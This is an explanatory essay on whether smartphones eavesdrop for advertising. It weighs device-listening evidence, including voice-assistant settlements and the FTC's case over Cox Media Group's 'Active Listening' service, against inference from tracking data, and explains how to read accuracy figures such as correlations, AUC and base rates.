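# How Much Can Be Inferred from Behavioural Traces Without Eavesdropping

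## Behavioural traces and how to read a claim of accuracy

Many people believe that their phones listen to them, usually because they have seen an advertisement for something they had just discussed in private. Scientific American's *No, Your Phone Is Not Eavesdropping on You* describes a typical case in which a friend mentions a brand of car, an advertisement for it appears on Facebook, and the phone's owner is sure that the phone has been spying. The belief persists despite many rebuttals. Muir (2026), in *No your phone isn’t listening to you*, complained that it was circulating again that summer.

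There are three competing explanations for advertisements that match a conversation. The first is that the phone, or a smart speaker in the room, picks up the conversation and passes it on to advertisers. The second is that companies don't need the conversation, because ordinary data such as searches, purchases and locations are enough to predict what a person wants. *Is my phone listening to me?*, a page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives this explanation. The third is that prediction is weaker than it looks and many of the matches are coincidences. The security company Kaspersky points out that people remember the advertisements that matched a conversation and forget the hundreds that did not.

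Each of these explanations can be partly true. Device tests provide direct evidence on whether phones listen. Telling good prediction from coincidence is harder, because that depends on how accurate predictions from ordinary data are, and published accuracy figures are easy to misread.

### Kinds of trace

A behavioural trace is a record that a person's action leaves behind, such as a search, a like, a purchase, a location or a message. Eavesdropping means capturing speech or other sound that the person did not mean to give to the device or service. A question to a voice assistant is therefore a trace, but if the assistant activates by mistake and records a conversation, that counts as eavesdropping, even if nobody planned it. An inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from data that do not directly record it. For example, it is fairly safe to infer from a receipt for dog food that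 the buyer owns a dog.

The most obvious kind of trace is content, meaning the posts, messages, reviews and pictures that people produce. *Measurement Method Options to Investigate Digital Screen Technology Use* separates content from the actions that surround it, such as clicks. Academic work has relied mainly on content. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that inferred facts about people from their online records, and language was by far the most common trace in the studies of gender. The evidence is uneven across attributes. Gender figured in 241 of the studies and age in 157, partly because an annual contest set researchers those two tasks, while only 13 studies tried to infer income and 9 tried to infer health.

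Choices, such as likes, searches, purchases, the apps a person opens and the songs they play, are a second kind of trace. A choice may contain no words, or only the few in a search query. Many choices are invisible to other people. Hinds and Joinson distinguish visible traces, such as tweets, from non-visible ones, such as the sequence of pages someone clicks through, which only the website or a tracking company can see. They borrow the term "behavioural residue" from personality research for traces that people leave without thinking about it.

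Metadata record who communicated with whom, when and where, but not the content. According to *Crime, inequality and public health*, a telephone company's call record holds the caller, the person called, the time, the duration and the antennas that carried the call. The pattern of calls can still be informative. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes how Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected the call and text logs of more than 800 volunteers. Without recordings of any calls, the researchers inferred that one volunteer had an irregular heartbeat, because the volunteer had phoned a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a heart-monitoring device. They drew such examples from a small selection of volunteers, so the cases show that metadata can support this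 kind of inference, but not how often it would succeed.

Sensor readings come from the device's hardware. *Behavioral Indicators on a Mobile Sensing Platform Predict Clinically Validated Psychiatric Symptoms* lists typical ones: the accelerometer and gyroscope measure how the phone moves, and satellite signals, phone masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks together give its position. The microphone is also a sensor, so the definition of eavesdropping depends on what the person meant to give, not on which component recorded it.

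The kinds of trace overlap in practice, since a single text message leaves content, metadata and perhaps a location. Phones also produce many traces. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, logged about 25 million events from 624 volunteers over 30 days, or about 1,350 events per person per day.

### Training a predictor and testing it on other people

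An inference like the one about the heart patient rests on the common knowledge that people who phone cardiologists often have heart trouble. Most of the research uses statistics instead. Researchers recruit people for whom they already have an independent answer, called the ground truth, such as a score on a personality questionnaire or a doctor's diagnosis. They turn each person's traces into numbers, such as calls per day or the share of phone use that falls at night. A program then searches for the weighting of those numbers that best reproduces the known answers. Finally, the researchers apply the resulting formula to people they kept out of the fitting and compare its output with their ground truth.

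Some of the questionnaire answers used as ground truth are unreliable, and a predictor tested against them can at best match them, errors included. Montag, Duke and Markowetz (2016) note in *Toward Psychoinformatics* that people shade their answers towards what seems socially desirable and misjudge things as simple as how long they spend on their phones.

The final step, testing the formula on people whose data were not used to fit it, matters because a formula with enough variables can match almost any data it is fitted to. Statisticians call it overfitting when a formula captures accidents of the sample along with real patterns. *Description, prediction and causation* recounts a demonstration in which a researcher generated 51 unrelated random variables for 100 imaginary cases and used 50 of them to "predict" the last. The fitted equation appeared to explain 60% of the variation, but it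 would have been useless on new cases.

Holding data back only helps if the researchers hold back the right data. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a small example. Suppose two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a program that has to classify a person it has no data on will be right about half the time. But suppose there are ten recordings of each person, and the researchers shuffle all forty before dividing them into training and test sets. The program is then tested on the same four people it was trained on. Anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is the slow healthy person, so the program can score 100% by recognising individuals, without learning anything about Parkinson's disease.

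Saeb and colleagues examined 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had made the mistake of putting recordings of the same people in both the training and test data. Among the studies that reported usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that made this mistake and 13% for those that kept people separate. The studies covered different conditions, so the method may not account for the whole gap. But Saeb and colleagues also found a gap when they tried both methods on one set of phone recordings, where the task was to identify activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. With data from two people, the error was 2% when the same people were in both the training and test data, and 27% when they were kept separate.

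Even when researchers test a formula on new people, those people usually come from the same study as the people used to build it. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, cite a review of 152 health studies in which 87% had no check on an independent dataset. They also object to the loose use of the word "prediction", since much of the research published under that name estimates something already true of the person, such as a current illness. They would reserve "prospective prediction" for future outcomes. The distinction matters for advertising because a formula that can identify extraverts may not be able to predict who will want a car next month.

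### What a correlation of 0.4 means

For attributes that come in degrees, such as extraversion, researchers usually report a correlation, written *r*, which ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted and measured scores move together. At 0 the predictions are useless, and at 1 they fall on a straight line with the measurements. Psychologists commonly treat 0.1 as small, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as large, a convention that *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* follows. The best correlation that Stachl and colleagues obtained for any personality trait from phone data was about 0.4, and predictions from Facebook likes reach a similar level.

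One way to interpret a correlation is to square it. As Montag and colleagues explain, *r* = 0.40 means that the predicted and measured scores share 16% of their variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. The other 84% has no linear relationship with the prediction. Using the predictor instead of guessing the average score for everybody would reduce the typical error by only about 8%.

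Squared correlations are hard to picture, and a ranking is easier. Take two people at random and ask which of them is the more extraverted. A coin toss gets this right half the time. If both sets of scores follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), a predictor with correlation *r* gets it right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

For *r* = 0.4, arcsin(0.4) is about 0.41. Dividing by π gives 0.13, and adding 0.5 gives 0.63. The predictor ranks about 63 pairs in 100 correctly, 13 more than a coin flip would.

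Li (2018), in *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)*, gives the same formula but reads it slightly differently. If the heights of fathers and sons correlate at 0.4, a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height. The two readings agree because of a property of the normal distribution. Let τ be the chance that the predictor orders a random pair correctly minus the chance that it orders them wrongly. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives τ = (2/π)·arcsin(*r*), and gives the same value for the corresponding measure of whether two scores fall on the same side of the middle. The chances of a correct order and a wrong order add up to 1, so the chance of a correct order is (1 + τ)/2, which is the formula above.

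| Correlation | Shared variance | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

### From a ranking to a flag

Other attributes, such as a diagnosis, are ones a person either has or lacks. Accuracy for these is usually reported as the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition ranks above a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Li gives a formula for this kind of comparison when scores in both groups are normally distributed. If the two groups have the same spread and people with the condition score one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) higher on average, the AUC is about 0.76, which means the predictor puts roughly one such pair in four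 in the wrong order.

Acting on the ranking means choosing a cut-off and flagging everyone above it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the attribute whom the predictor flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the predictor does not flag. The chance that a flagged person has the attribute, called the positive predictive value, depends on both of these and on the base rate, which is the share of the population with the attribute.

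Suppose a company screens 10,000 people for a condition that affects 5% of them, using a predictor with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The predictor flags 70% of the 500 affected people, or 350, and wrongly flags 20% of the 9,500 unaffected people, or 1,900.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 1,900 | 2,250 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 7,600 | 7,750 |
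| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,250 people flagged, 350 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 16%. The predictor is still respectable, since its AUC would be about 0.83 under the same assumptions about normal scores. Most of its flags are wrong because only 5% of people have the condition. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 78% of flags would be correct if half the population had the condition, and about 3% would be correct if 1% had it.

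A stricter cut-off would make a larger share of the flags correct but miss more of the affected people. With the same underlying scores, raising the specificity to 95% would lower the sensitivity to about 39%. The company would then have 195 correct flags and 475 false ones, so 29% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 305 of the 500 affected people.

Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, does not show most of this. In the example it is 79.5%, but a program that flagged nobody would score 95%. Hinds and Joinson report that predictions of gender often reach 80% or more, which is more informative because guessing between two groups of about equal size would give 50%. They complain that many studies publish an accuracy figure without the full breakdown of correct and incorrect judgements, so readers cannot work out a table like the one above.

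### Why an advertiser can use what a doctor cannot

Now suppose that the 5% are people about to buy a pram. An advertiser who shows 2,250 advertisements to people at random will reach about 112 of them. Showing them to the 2,250 flagged people instead will reach 350, three times as many. The 1,900 mistakes do little harm, because most people scroll past an irrelevant advertisement. Each of the 350 may find the match uncanny, and cannot see the 1,900 people who were wrongly flagged.

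The same is true of correlations. If *r* = 0.4 and scores are normally distributed, the 10% of people with the highest predicted extraversion will score, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. That difference is useful to someone selling party tickets to many people, but more than one in five of the people in that group will be less extraverted than average.

People have long argued over modest correlations for this reason. *Utility of Alternative Effect Size Statistics* (Zhang, 2018) cites the dispute over the SAT, an American college admissions test. Critics dismissed the test because it explained only 5.4 percentage points more variance than school grades alone, while defenders argued from the same evidence that it was worth having. An admissions office that makes thousands of decisions can gain from a small average improvement, but the test may well be wrong about any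 one applicant.

Whether a flag justifies a verdict on one person depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm it would do if wrong. An insurer who treated all 2,250 people flagged in the screening example as ill would be wrong about 1,900 of them. A doctor could still use the flag to decide whom to examine, since it raises the chance of illness from 5% to 16%, but would need to examine them before making a diagnosis. A larger study would not change this. Cao and colleagues explain that recruiting more participants makes researchers surer that two groups differ on average, but does not change how far the groups overlap, which determines how well a score separates one individual from another.

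## The case that devices listen

The belief that devices listen is widespread. In *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 smartphone users in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland in spring 2023. They asked how likely it was that an advertisement matching an offline conversation had appeared because a device was listening. In the US, 72% thought this at least somewhat likely, compared with 56% in the Netherlands and 57% in Poland. *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2024), an earlier paper on the same samples, puts the share between half and two-thirds.

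About 78% of the Americans thought they had seen such an advertisement themselves, according to the University of Minnesota's *The Silent Eavesdropper*. Segijn and colleagues asked people to explain the match in their own words before showing them any list of explanations. Among the Americans who had definitely seen one, 47% mentioned listening and 21% mentioned data about them. Listening came up less often in Poland (28%) and the Netherlands (20%). The figures for listening are probably too low, because the researchers did not count the many answers that hinted at it without naming a device.

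Some believers said that the matches happened too often, or that the product was too unusual, for it to be chance. Others pointed to the timing, with one advertisement arriving two minutes after the conversation. Some said they had never searched for the product or even thought about it before. If true, this would be the most serious reason, because it would rule out the most obvious alternative, that the advertisement was based on a search. But a few sceptical respondents pointed out that people forget what they have searched for.

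The respondents did not treat the explanations as mutually exclusive. Segijn and colleagues also asked them to rate their belief in priming, the idea that a conversation makes an advertisement more noticeable, as well as in coincidence and two kinds of online data. The average ratings are below, with higher numbers meaning stronger belief.

| Explanation | US | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
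| A device was listening | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| The conversation made the advertisement stand out | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Coincidence | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Online data about preferences and interests | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Earlier searches or shopping for the product | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

In all three countries, people found their own earlier searches and shopping a more convincing explanation than a listening device. Many evidently think companies both track this activity and listen.

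A tendency to believe conspiracy theories accounts for only a small part of the belief that devices listen. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about secret organisations and hidden motives were more likely to believe in listening, but the correlations were 0.28 to 0.38, which leaves at least 85% of the variance unexplained. Being good with technology made no significant difference. People who had noticed more matching advertisements were also more likely to believe (correlations of 0.21 to 0.32), though either could lead to the other, since someone who already suspects their phone will look out for matches.

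### Who could be listening

In *Is My Phone Listening in?*, Kröger and Raschke (2019) examined whether a company could listen to phone users on a large scale without getting caught. They found no evidence that companies were eavesdropping to target advertisements, but argued that nobody had disproved it and that the tests people cited as disproof would have missed a competent eavesdropper.

The argument that devices listen starts with access to the microphone. An app needs the user's permission, but many apps ask for it and users rarely think hard about the request. In a sample of more than 17,000 popular Android apps, 43.8% asked to record audio. In a survey of 308 Android users, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and no more than 3% could correctly answer questions about what the permissions meant.

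App developers also commonly add ready-made code from other companies, called libraries, to show advertisements or measure how people use the app. A library has the same microphone permission as the app and can often connect to the internet by itself. The developer may not understand the library's code, which can change while the app is running. A user who gives a trusted app access to the microphone could therefore unknowingly give an advertising company access too.

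The remaining suspect is the maker of the operating system, which is Apple or Google for nearly all phones. The operating system controls both the microphone and the on-screen indicator that shows when the microphone is on. Apple keeps its system's code secret, and Google does the same with important parts of Android. Outside experts can monitor a phone's connections, but they cannot see everything that happens inside it.

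The company that records the speech need not choose the advertisements. In Kröger and Raschke's account, the provider of a software library might extract a person's interests from a recording and sell them through intermediaries to an advertising network, which then picks the audience for a campaign. The person who sees the advertisement cannot trace it back to the recording, and the network may not know where the information came from. This weakens the objection that every advertiser would have to know about the recording, although whoever wrote and ran the recording software would still have to keep it secret.

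Kröger and Raschke also describe reports of advertisements that did not fit the person's age, interests or relationship status. Such advertisements are a problem for the view that companies only predict what people want, because a good profile should not have produced them. But they are weak evidence of listening, since some advertisers pay to reach almost everybody.

### What listening would cost

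Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, argued that listening to everybody would be technically and economically unfeasible. Kröger and Raschke accept that such estimates are reasonable if phones constantly stream audio to a server, but they reject the assumption that an eavesdropper would do it that way.

The amounts of data involved show why this matters. Suppose that a phone records for ten hours a day at 16 kilobits per second, a low rate at which speech is still understandable. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds and there are eight bits in a byte, so the recording takes up

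16,000 × 36,000 / 8 = 72,000,000 bytes, or 72 MB.

Over a month this comes to more than 2 GB, which would show up on many people's data bills. Suppose instead that the phone turns the speech into text and deletes the recording. One person says very roughly 16,000 words a day. At about six bytes a word, including spaces, the transcript is about 100 kB, the size of a small photograph. For 100 million phones, a day's audio would come to 7,200 terabytes and a day's transcripts to 10 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

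Transcribing everything takes a lot of processing power, but an eavesdropper could use much less by listening only for a few chosen words. Kröger and Raschke point out that this keyword spotting can run on chips far weaker than those in a phone. García Martínez had objected that advertisers care about millions of product names, too many for a phone to detect. But the phone could instead detect words that signal interest, such as "love" or "great", and keep only the next few seconds for closer analysis. Ten seconds of audio at the rate above is 20 kB, so twenty such clips a day would take up 400 kB. A company has patented this method for targeted advertising, though the patent does not show that anyone has used it.

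A phone could reduce the data further by recording only at promising moments, such as in certain places, at certain times of day or when the room gets loud. Recording one minute in every ten would cut the 72 MB to 7.2 MB, even without a transcript.

Listening would be harder to detect if an app transcribed speech on the device and sent only the text. Researchers looking for large audio uploads could easily overlook a short transcript, especially if the app encrypted it. A scan of 17,260 Android apps found no secret audio uploads but could not rule out that apps were sending transcripts.

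García Martínez also doubted that overheard speech would be worth much, because an advertiser would need to know who was speaking, and in what context, to work out what the speakers wanted to buy. Kröger and Raschke reply that location and browsing records have the same weakness and companies collect them anyway. The reply is fair, but it does not show that speech would add enough to companies' existing data to justify the risk. Kröger and Raschke say that they cannot estimate how likely such an operation is or whether it would be profitable.

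### Listening without a microphone

A phone's motion sensors might also pick up speech, because sound makes the phone vibrate slightly. In 2019 apps could read these sensors without asking permission. Kröger and Raschke describe an experiment in which researchers used a phone's gyroscope to identify a speaker's gender, tell speakers apart and recognise some words, though not very accurately. In another, researchers used the accelerometer to recognise a small set of words about as well as commercial software for detecting wake words, the phrases that activate a voice assistant.

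Motion sensors are badly suited to picking up speech. Android limited the accelerometer to 200 readings a second, and at that rate a sensor can directly represent vibrations only up to 100 hertz (cycles per second). The basic pitch of a man's voice is typically between 85 and 155 hertz, and a woman's between 165 and 255. Tones above 100 hertz still register, but they appear as lower ones. At 200 readings a second, a tone of 130 hertz produces the same pattern as one of 70 hertz. Software can use some of this distorted information.

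Both experiments used loudspeakers instead of people talking. In the gyroscope experiment, the loudspeaker and the phone stood on the same surface, so the vibrations may have travelled through it instead of through the air. Another team tested live speech and saw no apparent effect on the sensors. Motion sensors are therefore an unlikely way to collect conversations for advertising.

### What has changed since 2019

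In 2019, Kröger and Raschke wrote that full speech recognition could need too much processing power to run on a phone. Phones can now transcribe dictation without an internet connection, so an eavesdropper would no longer have to choose between uploading audio and listening for a few keywords. This removes much of the objection that eavesdropping would use too many resources, though constant transcription would still drain the battery.

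The other development makes secret listening harder. When Kröger and Raschke wrote, iPhones turned the status bar red if an app recorded in the background. Android had only just introduced a similar warning, and some older versions still in use gave none. iPhones now show a small icon when an app is using the microphone, as the technology news site 404 Media noted in 2023, and current Android phones have a similar indicator. An app that recorded for hours a day would keep the icon lit all that time, and among millions of users, somebody would probably notice.

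The indicators are not a complete safeguard. Users can't see an icon while the screen is off, and experimenters had already found ways around the earlier warnings. The operating system draws the icon, so it offers no protection against the system's maker. Apps and libraries are therefore less plausible suspects than they were in 2019, while the case against Apple and Google has hardly changed. Google has a possible motive, since advertising made up 85% of its parent company Alphabet's revenue in 2018, but it would face enormous legal and reputational damage if it were caught listening.

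### When devices have picked up sound

Companies have used microphones in ways their customers did not expect, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. The closest precedent in advertising is the ultrasonic beacon, a sound too high-pitched for people to hear. Shops can play these beacons through loudspeakers, and advertisers can hide them in television commercials. An app listening for the beacon can then report that the phone's owner visited the shop or was near a television showing the commercial.

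Kröger and Raschke reported that several hundred apps listened for coded signals, often without properly telling their users. Some of the apps were for children, and some could pick up the signals while the phone was locked in a pocket. This counts as eavesdropping, and it shows that such apps could get through Apple's and Google's checks. But detecting a coded signal is much simpler than understanding a conversation. Researchers also found the apps, which suggests that an advertising scheme involving hundreds of apps is hard to hide.

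Voice assistants are a precedent involving actual speech. Assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant have to monitor sound continuously to detect their wake words. Sometimes they mistake another sound for the wake word and start recording, an error known as a false accept. Users sued Apple and Google, claiming that the assistants had recorded private conversations this way and that the companies had used those conversations for advertising.

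In December 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* reports that some plaintiffs had talked about Air Jordan trainers or the restaurant chain Olive Garden and then seen advertisements for them. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million but denied wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The court has since given final approval to the Google settlement, and Rijo's *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the lawyers will receive $22.7 million and about 1.49 million claimants will get between $2 and $56 each.

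No court ruled that either company had used recordings to choose advertisements. Many people read these settlements as confessions, but companies often settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. False accepts are a real problem, but in the examples above, the plaintiffs' evidence that recordings were used for advertising was the same kind of coincidence that started the argument.

Many smart televisions also identify what a household watches by matching short samples of the picture or sound they are playing against a library of known programmes, a technique called automatic content recognition. This doesn't require a microphone, because the programme is already passing through the set. Advertising based on this data could still look convincingly like eavesdropping. A documentary about Portugal may well lead a couple to talk about going there, and it may also lead an advertiser who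 knows they watched it to show them flights to Lisbon.

Spies and criminals do turn phones into listening devices. Kröger and Raschke describe spyware that took control of the cameras and microphones on the phones of more than 100 Israeli servicemen. They also cite a 2012 US court ruling confirming that police can get authorisation to use a suspect's phone as a bug. These cases prove that secret listening is technically possible, but they are weak evidence that advertisers do it. A spy may spend heavily to hear one valuable target, whereas an advertiser would have to listen cheaply to millions of people whose conversations are mostly worthless to it.

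### The "Active Listening" affair

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an Atlanta company that owns local television and radio stations and sells marketing services to small businesses, began offering a service called Active Listening. The company said the service could find customers from their everyday conversations. According to a later Gizmodo article, the company's website openly affirmed what many people suspected: "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You."

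404 Media reported on the service in December 2023. On the website, Cox gave examples of remarks that the service could supposedly detect, such as someone noticing mould on the ceiling or worrying that their car lease was about to end. A business could claim a territory with a radius of 10 or 20 miles, and Cox would show advertisements to people there who had talked about needing what the business sold. Cox also assured customers that this was legal because people agree to it when they accept the terms of an app or a software update. A marketing professional told 404 Media that they had got rid of all their Amazon Echo speakers after hearing the sales pitch.

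Cox deleted the claims from its website, but 404 Media then obtained the slides Cox had been sending to potential customers. 404 Media reported in *Here’s the Pitch Deck for ‘Active Listening’ Ad Targeting* that Cox had named Facebook, Google, Amazon and Bing as partners. Google removed Cox from its programme for advertising partners after 404 Media asked about the slides. EMARKETER's *‘Active Listening’ pitch deck prompts questions about ad targeting and privacy* gives the prices as $100 a day for the smaller territory and $200 for the larger one.

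The slides convinced some readers that devices were listening. The software developer Willison (2026), who has argued against the listening theory for years, disagreed when he read them in 2024. The last slides told customers to upload data on past buyers, choose keywords and put a tracking pixel (a tiny invisible image that records visits) on their websites, which is how ordinary online advertising works. Willison guessed that the marketing team had invented an exciting name for a familiar service and got carried away. Cox said that its businesses did not listen to conversations and used only anonymised data from other companies.

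After an investigation, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced complaints in May 2026 against Cox and two smaller firms that had worked with it, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data. The companies had bought lists of email addresses from data brokers, which choose people they presume to have certain interests or characteristics, and resold the lists at a large markup. The territories were also fictitious, since the lists covered the whole country and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the business that had paid.

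Cox's sales staff had answers ready for doubtful customers. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* alleges that MindSift wrote many of them. One answer said that "voice related behaviors" made up 40% to 50% of the data. The staff also named Amazon, Google and Samsung as sources, and reminded customers that almost every app asks to use the microphone. These same facts make the suspicion that devices listen plausible to the public, and they worked just as well as sales material without any recordings to support them.

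Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The FTC intends to use the $930,000 to compensate Cox's customers. It made the orders final on 26 August 2026. They last for at least 20 years and forbid the companies to misrepresent how they collect or use voice data, which the marketing news site PPC Land notes includes transcripts as well as recordings. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing, and Cox said it had relied on a supplier's marketing materials, as reported in The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026).

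The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's account, but there is little dispute on the main point because Cox had also said that it did not listen. The theory has therefore lost what had looked like its best evidence, a company's own admission. The case shows that one product was fake, but the FTC did not investigate whether some other company had a real one. The FTC did say that a working version would also have been illegal, because clicking through an app's terms does not amount to consent to such use of people's voices. A company that really was listening would thus have a strong reason not to advertise it.

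The affair also shows how little an advertiser may know about where its audience comes from. Cox's customers paid for the service and could measure its results, yet the company kept pitching it until mid-2024. A business owner who received a list and made a few sales could not tell from those sales whether anyone had overheard a conversation. Marketers who say that phones listen may sincerely believe it, but some may have learned it from a sales pitch like this one.

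## The case that traces are enough

Cox's customers thought they were paying for overheard conversations, but received lists of email addresses from data brokers. Most privacy researchers and campaigners think similarly ordinary data explain the advertisements people blame on listening. They don't tell people that they are imagining the surveillance, and EFF says that people who feel surveilled are right.

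### From an action to an advertisement

When someone looks at a tent on a shop's website, and the shop has put Facebook's tracking pixel on the page, the pixel reports the visit to Facebook. In an app, a software library does the same job. The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024), a staff report on nine social media and video companies, found that these tools could pass on the items people bought, the search terms they entered and what they typed into forms.

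Some browsers now block part of this tracking, and since 2021 iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many companies get around these limits. Consumer Reports' *Who Shares Your Information With Facebook* explains that a shop can send the same record directly from its own server to Facebook's, so the customer's browser cannot detect or block it.

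Facebook then has to work out who looked at the tent. This is easy if the person is logged in to Facebook or has given the shop an email address that Facebook also holds. Other companies rely on cookies, which are small files that identify a browser, or on the advertising ID built into a phone.

A company can guess which devices belong to the same person even without a shared login. *GraphTrack* (2022) describes a tracker that records which websites each device visits and from which IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If a phone and a laptop often use the same connection and visit similar sites, they probably belong to the same person. *Talon* (Solomos, Ilia and colleagues, 2018) found that companies making such guesses were present on about 27% of the 10,000 most popular websites. Including companies that link devices through logins raised the figure to about 80%.

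Data brokers add information from elsewhere, such as a person's age, address and car. Most of the companies in the FTC report that sold advertising also bought data on household income, location and interests from brokers and similar sources. Brokers' records contain many errors, but they let an advertiser reach people who have never visited its website.

An advertiser can also ask a platform to find people who resemble its customers. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) describes how this worked on Facebook. The advertiser uploaded its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, and Facebook matched them to accounts. The advertiser then chose a country and a share of that country's Facebook users, from 1% to 10%, and Facebook selected a "lookalike audience" of that size, made up of people similar to the customers. In a country with 50 million users, choosing 1% would produce an audience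 of 500,000.

Lookalike audiences can explain why people see advertisements for things they have never searched for. EFF gives the example of someone who sees an advertisement for bed sheets because other people who bought the same mattress later bought sheets. As with the prams, the advertiser can benefit even if most of the audience has no interest in the product.

Finally, many websites and apps choose which advertisement to show through an auction called real-time bidding. According to EPIC's *What is Real Time Bidding*, a company acting for the website sends the visitor's data to an exchange, which passes them to companies that bid on behalf of advertisers. The data can include an advertising ID, an IP address, a location and the person's interests. Each bidder compares them with its own records and decides whether to bid. The process takes milliseconds, according to the UK's data protection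 regulator, the ICO (2019).

Losing bidders also receive the data and can keep it. According to EFF's account of the FTC's case against Mobilewalla, the data broker collected information on more than a billion people, an estimated 60% of it from these auctions. Mobilewalla sorted people into groups for advertisers, including "pregnant women". The auctions therefore supply some of the data that brokers sell for targeting later ads.

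### How much data companies collect

In 2023 Consumer Reports asked volunteers to download Facebook's records of data sent by advertisers. Together, the files of 709 people listed more than 186,000 companies. The average file listed 2,230, and LiveRamp, a data broker, appeared in 96% of them.

The volunteers were not a representative sample, and many had an interest in privacy. One person's file named nearly 48,000 companies, about a quarter of all those found, so the total depends heavily on who took part. The average is also a poor measure of how well companies knew the volunteers. A car dealer in a Texas town of about 25,000 people sent data on roughly 10% of the volunteers, although only 6.6% of them lived in Texas. Consumer Reports suspects dealers like this one used large lists from brokers.

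The FTC report covers the practices of nine companies in 2019 and 2020. Some could produce only broad categories of the data they held on users, while others handed over spreadsheets with thousands of entries. The interests they recorded included "newlyweds" and "divorce support", which reveal more about a person's life than a taste in food or music. Only one company let users download the advertising categories it had put them in.

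The best-known figure for the auctions comes from a campaign group, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Its report *The scale of Real-Time Bidding data broadcasts in the U.S. and Europe* (2022) estimates that the industry broadcasts an average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, or about once every 77 seconds over 16 waking hours. Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the US.

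### When a friend does the searching

The most uncanny advertisements are for something a person has talked about but never searched for. The other person in the conversation may have searched for it, and one person's search could affect another's advertisements in several ways.

One behavioural trace is a shared internet connection. In *An Empirical Study of Mobile Ad Targeting*, Book and Wallach (2015) simulated 32 phones, many of them on volunteers' home connections, and collected advertisements from Google's AdMob network for a month. Each simulated phone had a new advertising ID and no browsing history, so phones with the same apps should have received similar advertisements, but some appeared mainly on one phone. For example, one phone received advertisements for a casino and blackjack, and another for a Christian school and a Japanese art auction.

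When Book and Wallach showed the volunteers these lists, several said the advertisements seemed related to their own browsing. The simulated phones shared no cookies with the volunteers' browsers, so the most likely link was the IP address. But people can often find a connection to their own lives in a list of advertisements, and Book and Wallach do not report checking whether the volunteers would have seen a similar connection in someone else's list.

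Solomos and colleagues ran a more controlled test with automated browsing and no logins. They first had a phone visit fashion and beauty websites for two days while three computers used the same connection. Sharing a connection was not enough to give the computers the same mix of advertisements as the phone.

They then ran longer tests with ten invented sets of interests. One computer shared the phone's connection and another did not. In tests where the phone did most of the browsing, a program could tell the advertisements on the two computers apart with an average AUC of 0.78. When the researchers chose websites with more trackers known to link devices, the AUC rose above 0.9. These figures measure how well the researchers could detect a link, not how often a search on one device leads to an advertisement on another. Because the two computers were on different connections, the program may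 also have picked up differences unrelated to the phone.

Solomos and colleagues imitated one person with several devices. But a company that relies on the connection may be unable to tell a person with two devices from a couple with one each, so it could use the same technique and show one partner advertisements based on the other's searches.

Platforms also know who a person's friends are. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) says that Facebook probably used friends' characteristics to infer a person's interests, though the company did not disclose its method. In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri denied that the app listens to its users, according to NDTV's *We Do Not Listen To Your Microphone* (2025). Storyboard18's *Instagram CEO Adam Mosseri denies using phone microphones to eavesdrop on users* reports that he also said the interests of friends and similar users affect which advertisements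 a person sees.

Mosseri has an obvious motive to deny that Instagram listens, but less reason to invent a role for friends' interests in choosing ads. He did not say how large that role is. The FTC report found that some companies used information about friends, and a few used contacts from people's address books, to choose which posts and videos to show. It does not say that they chose ads this way.

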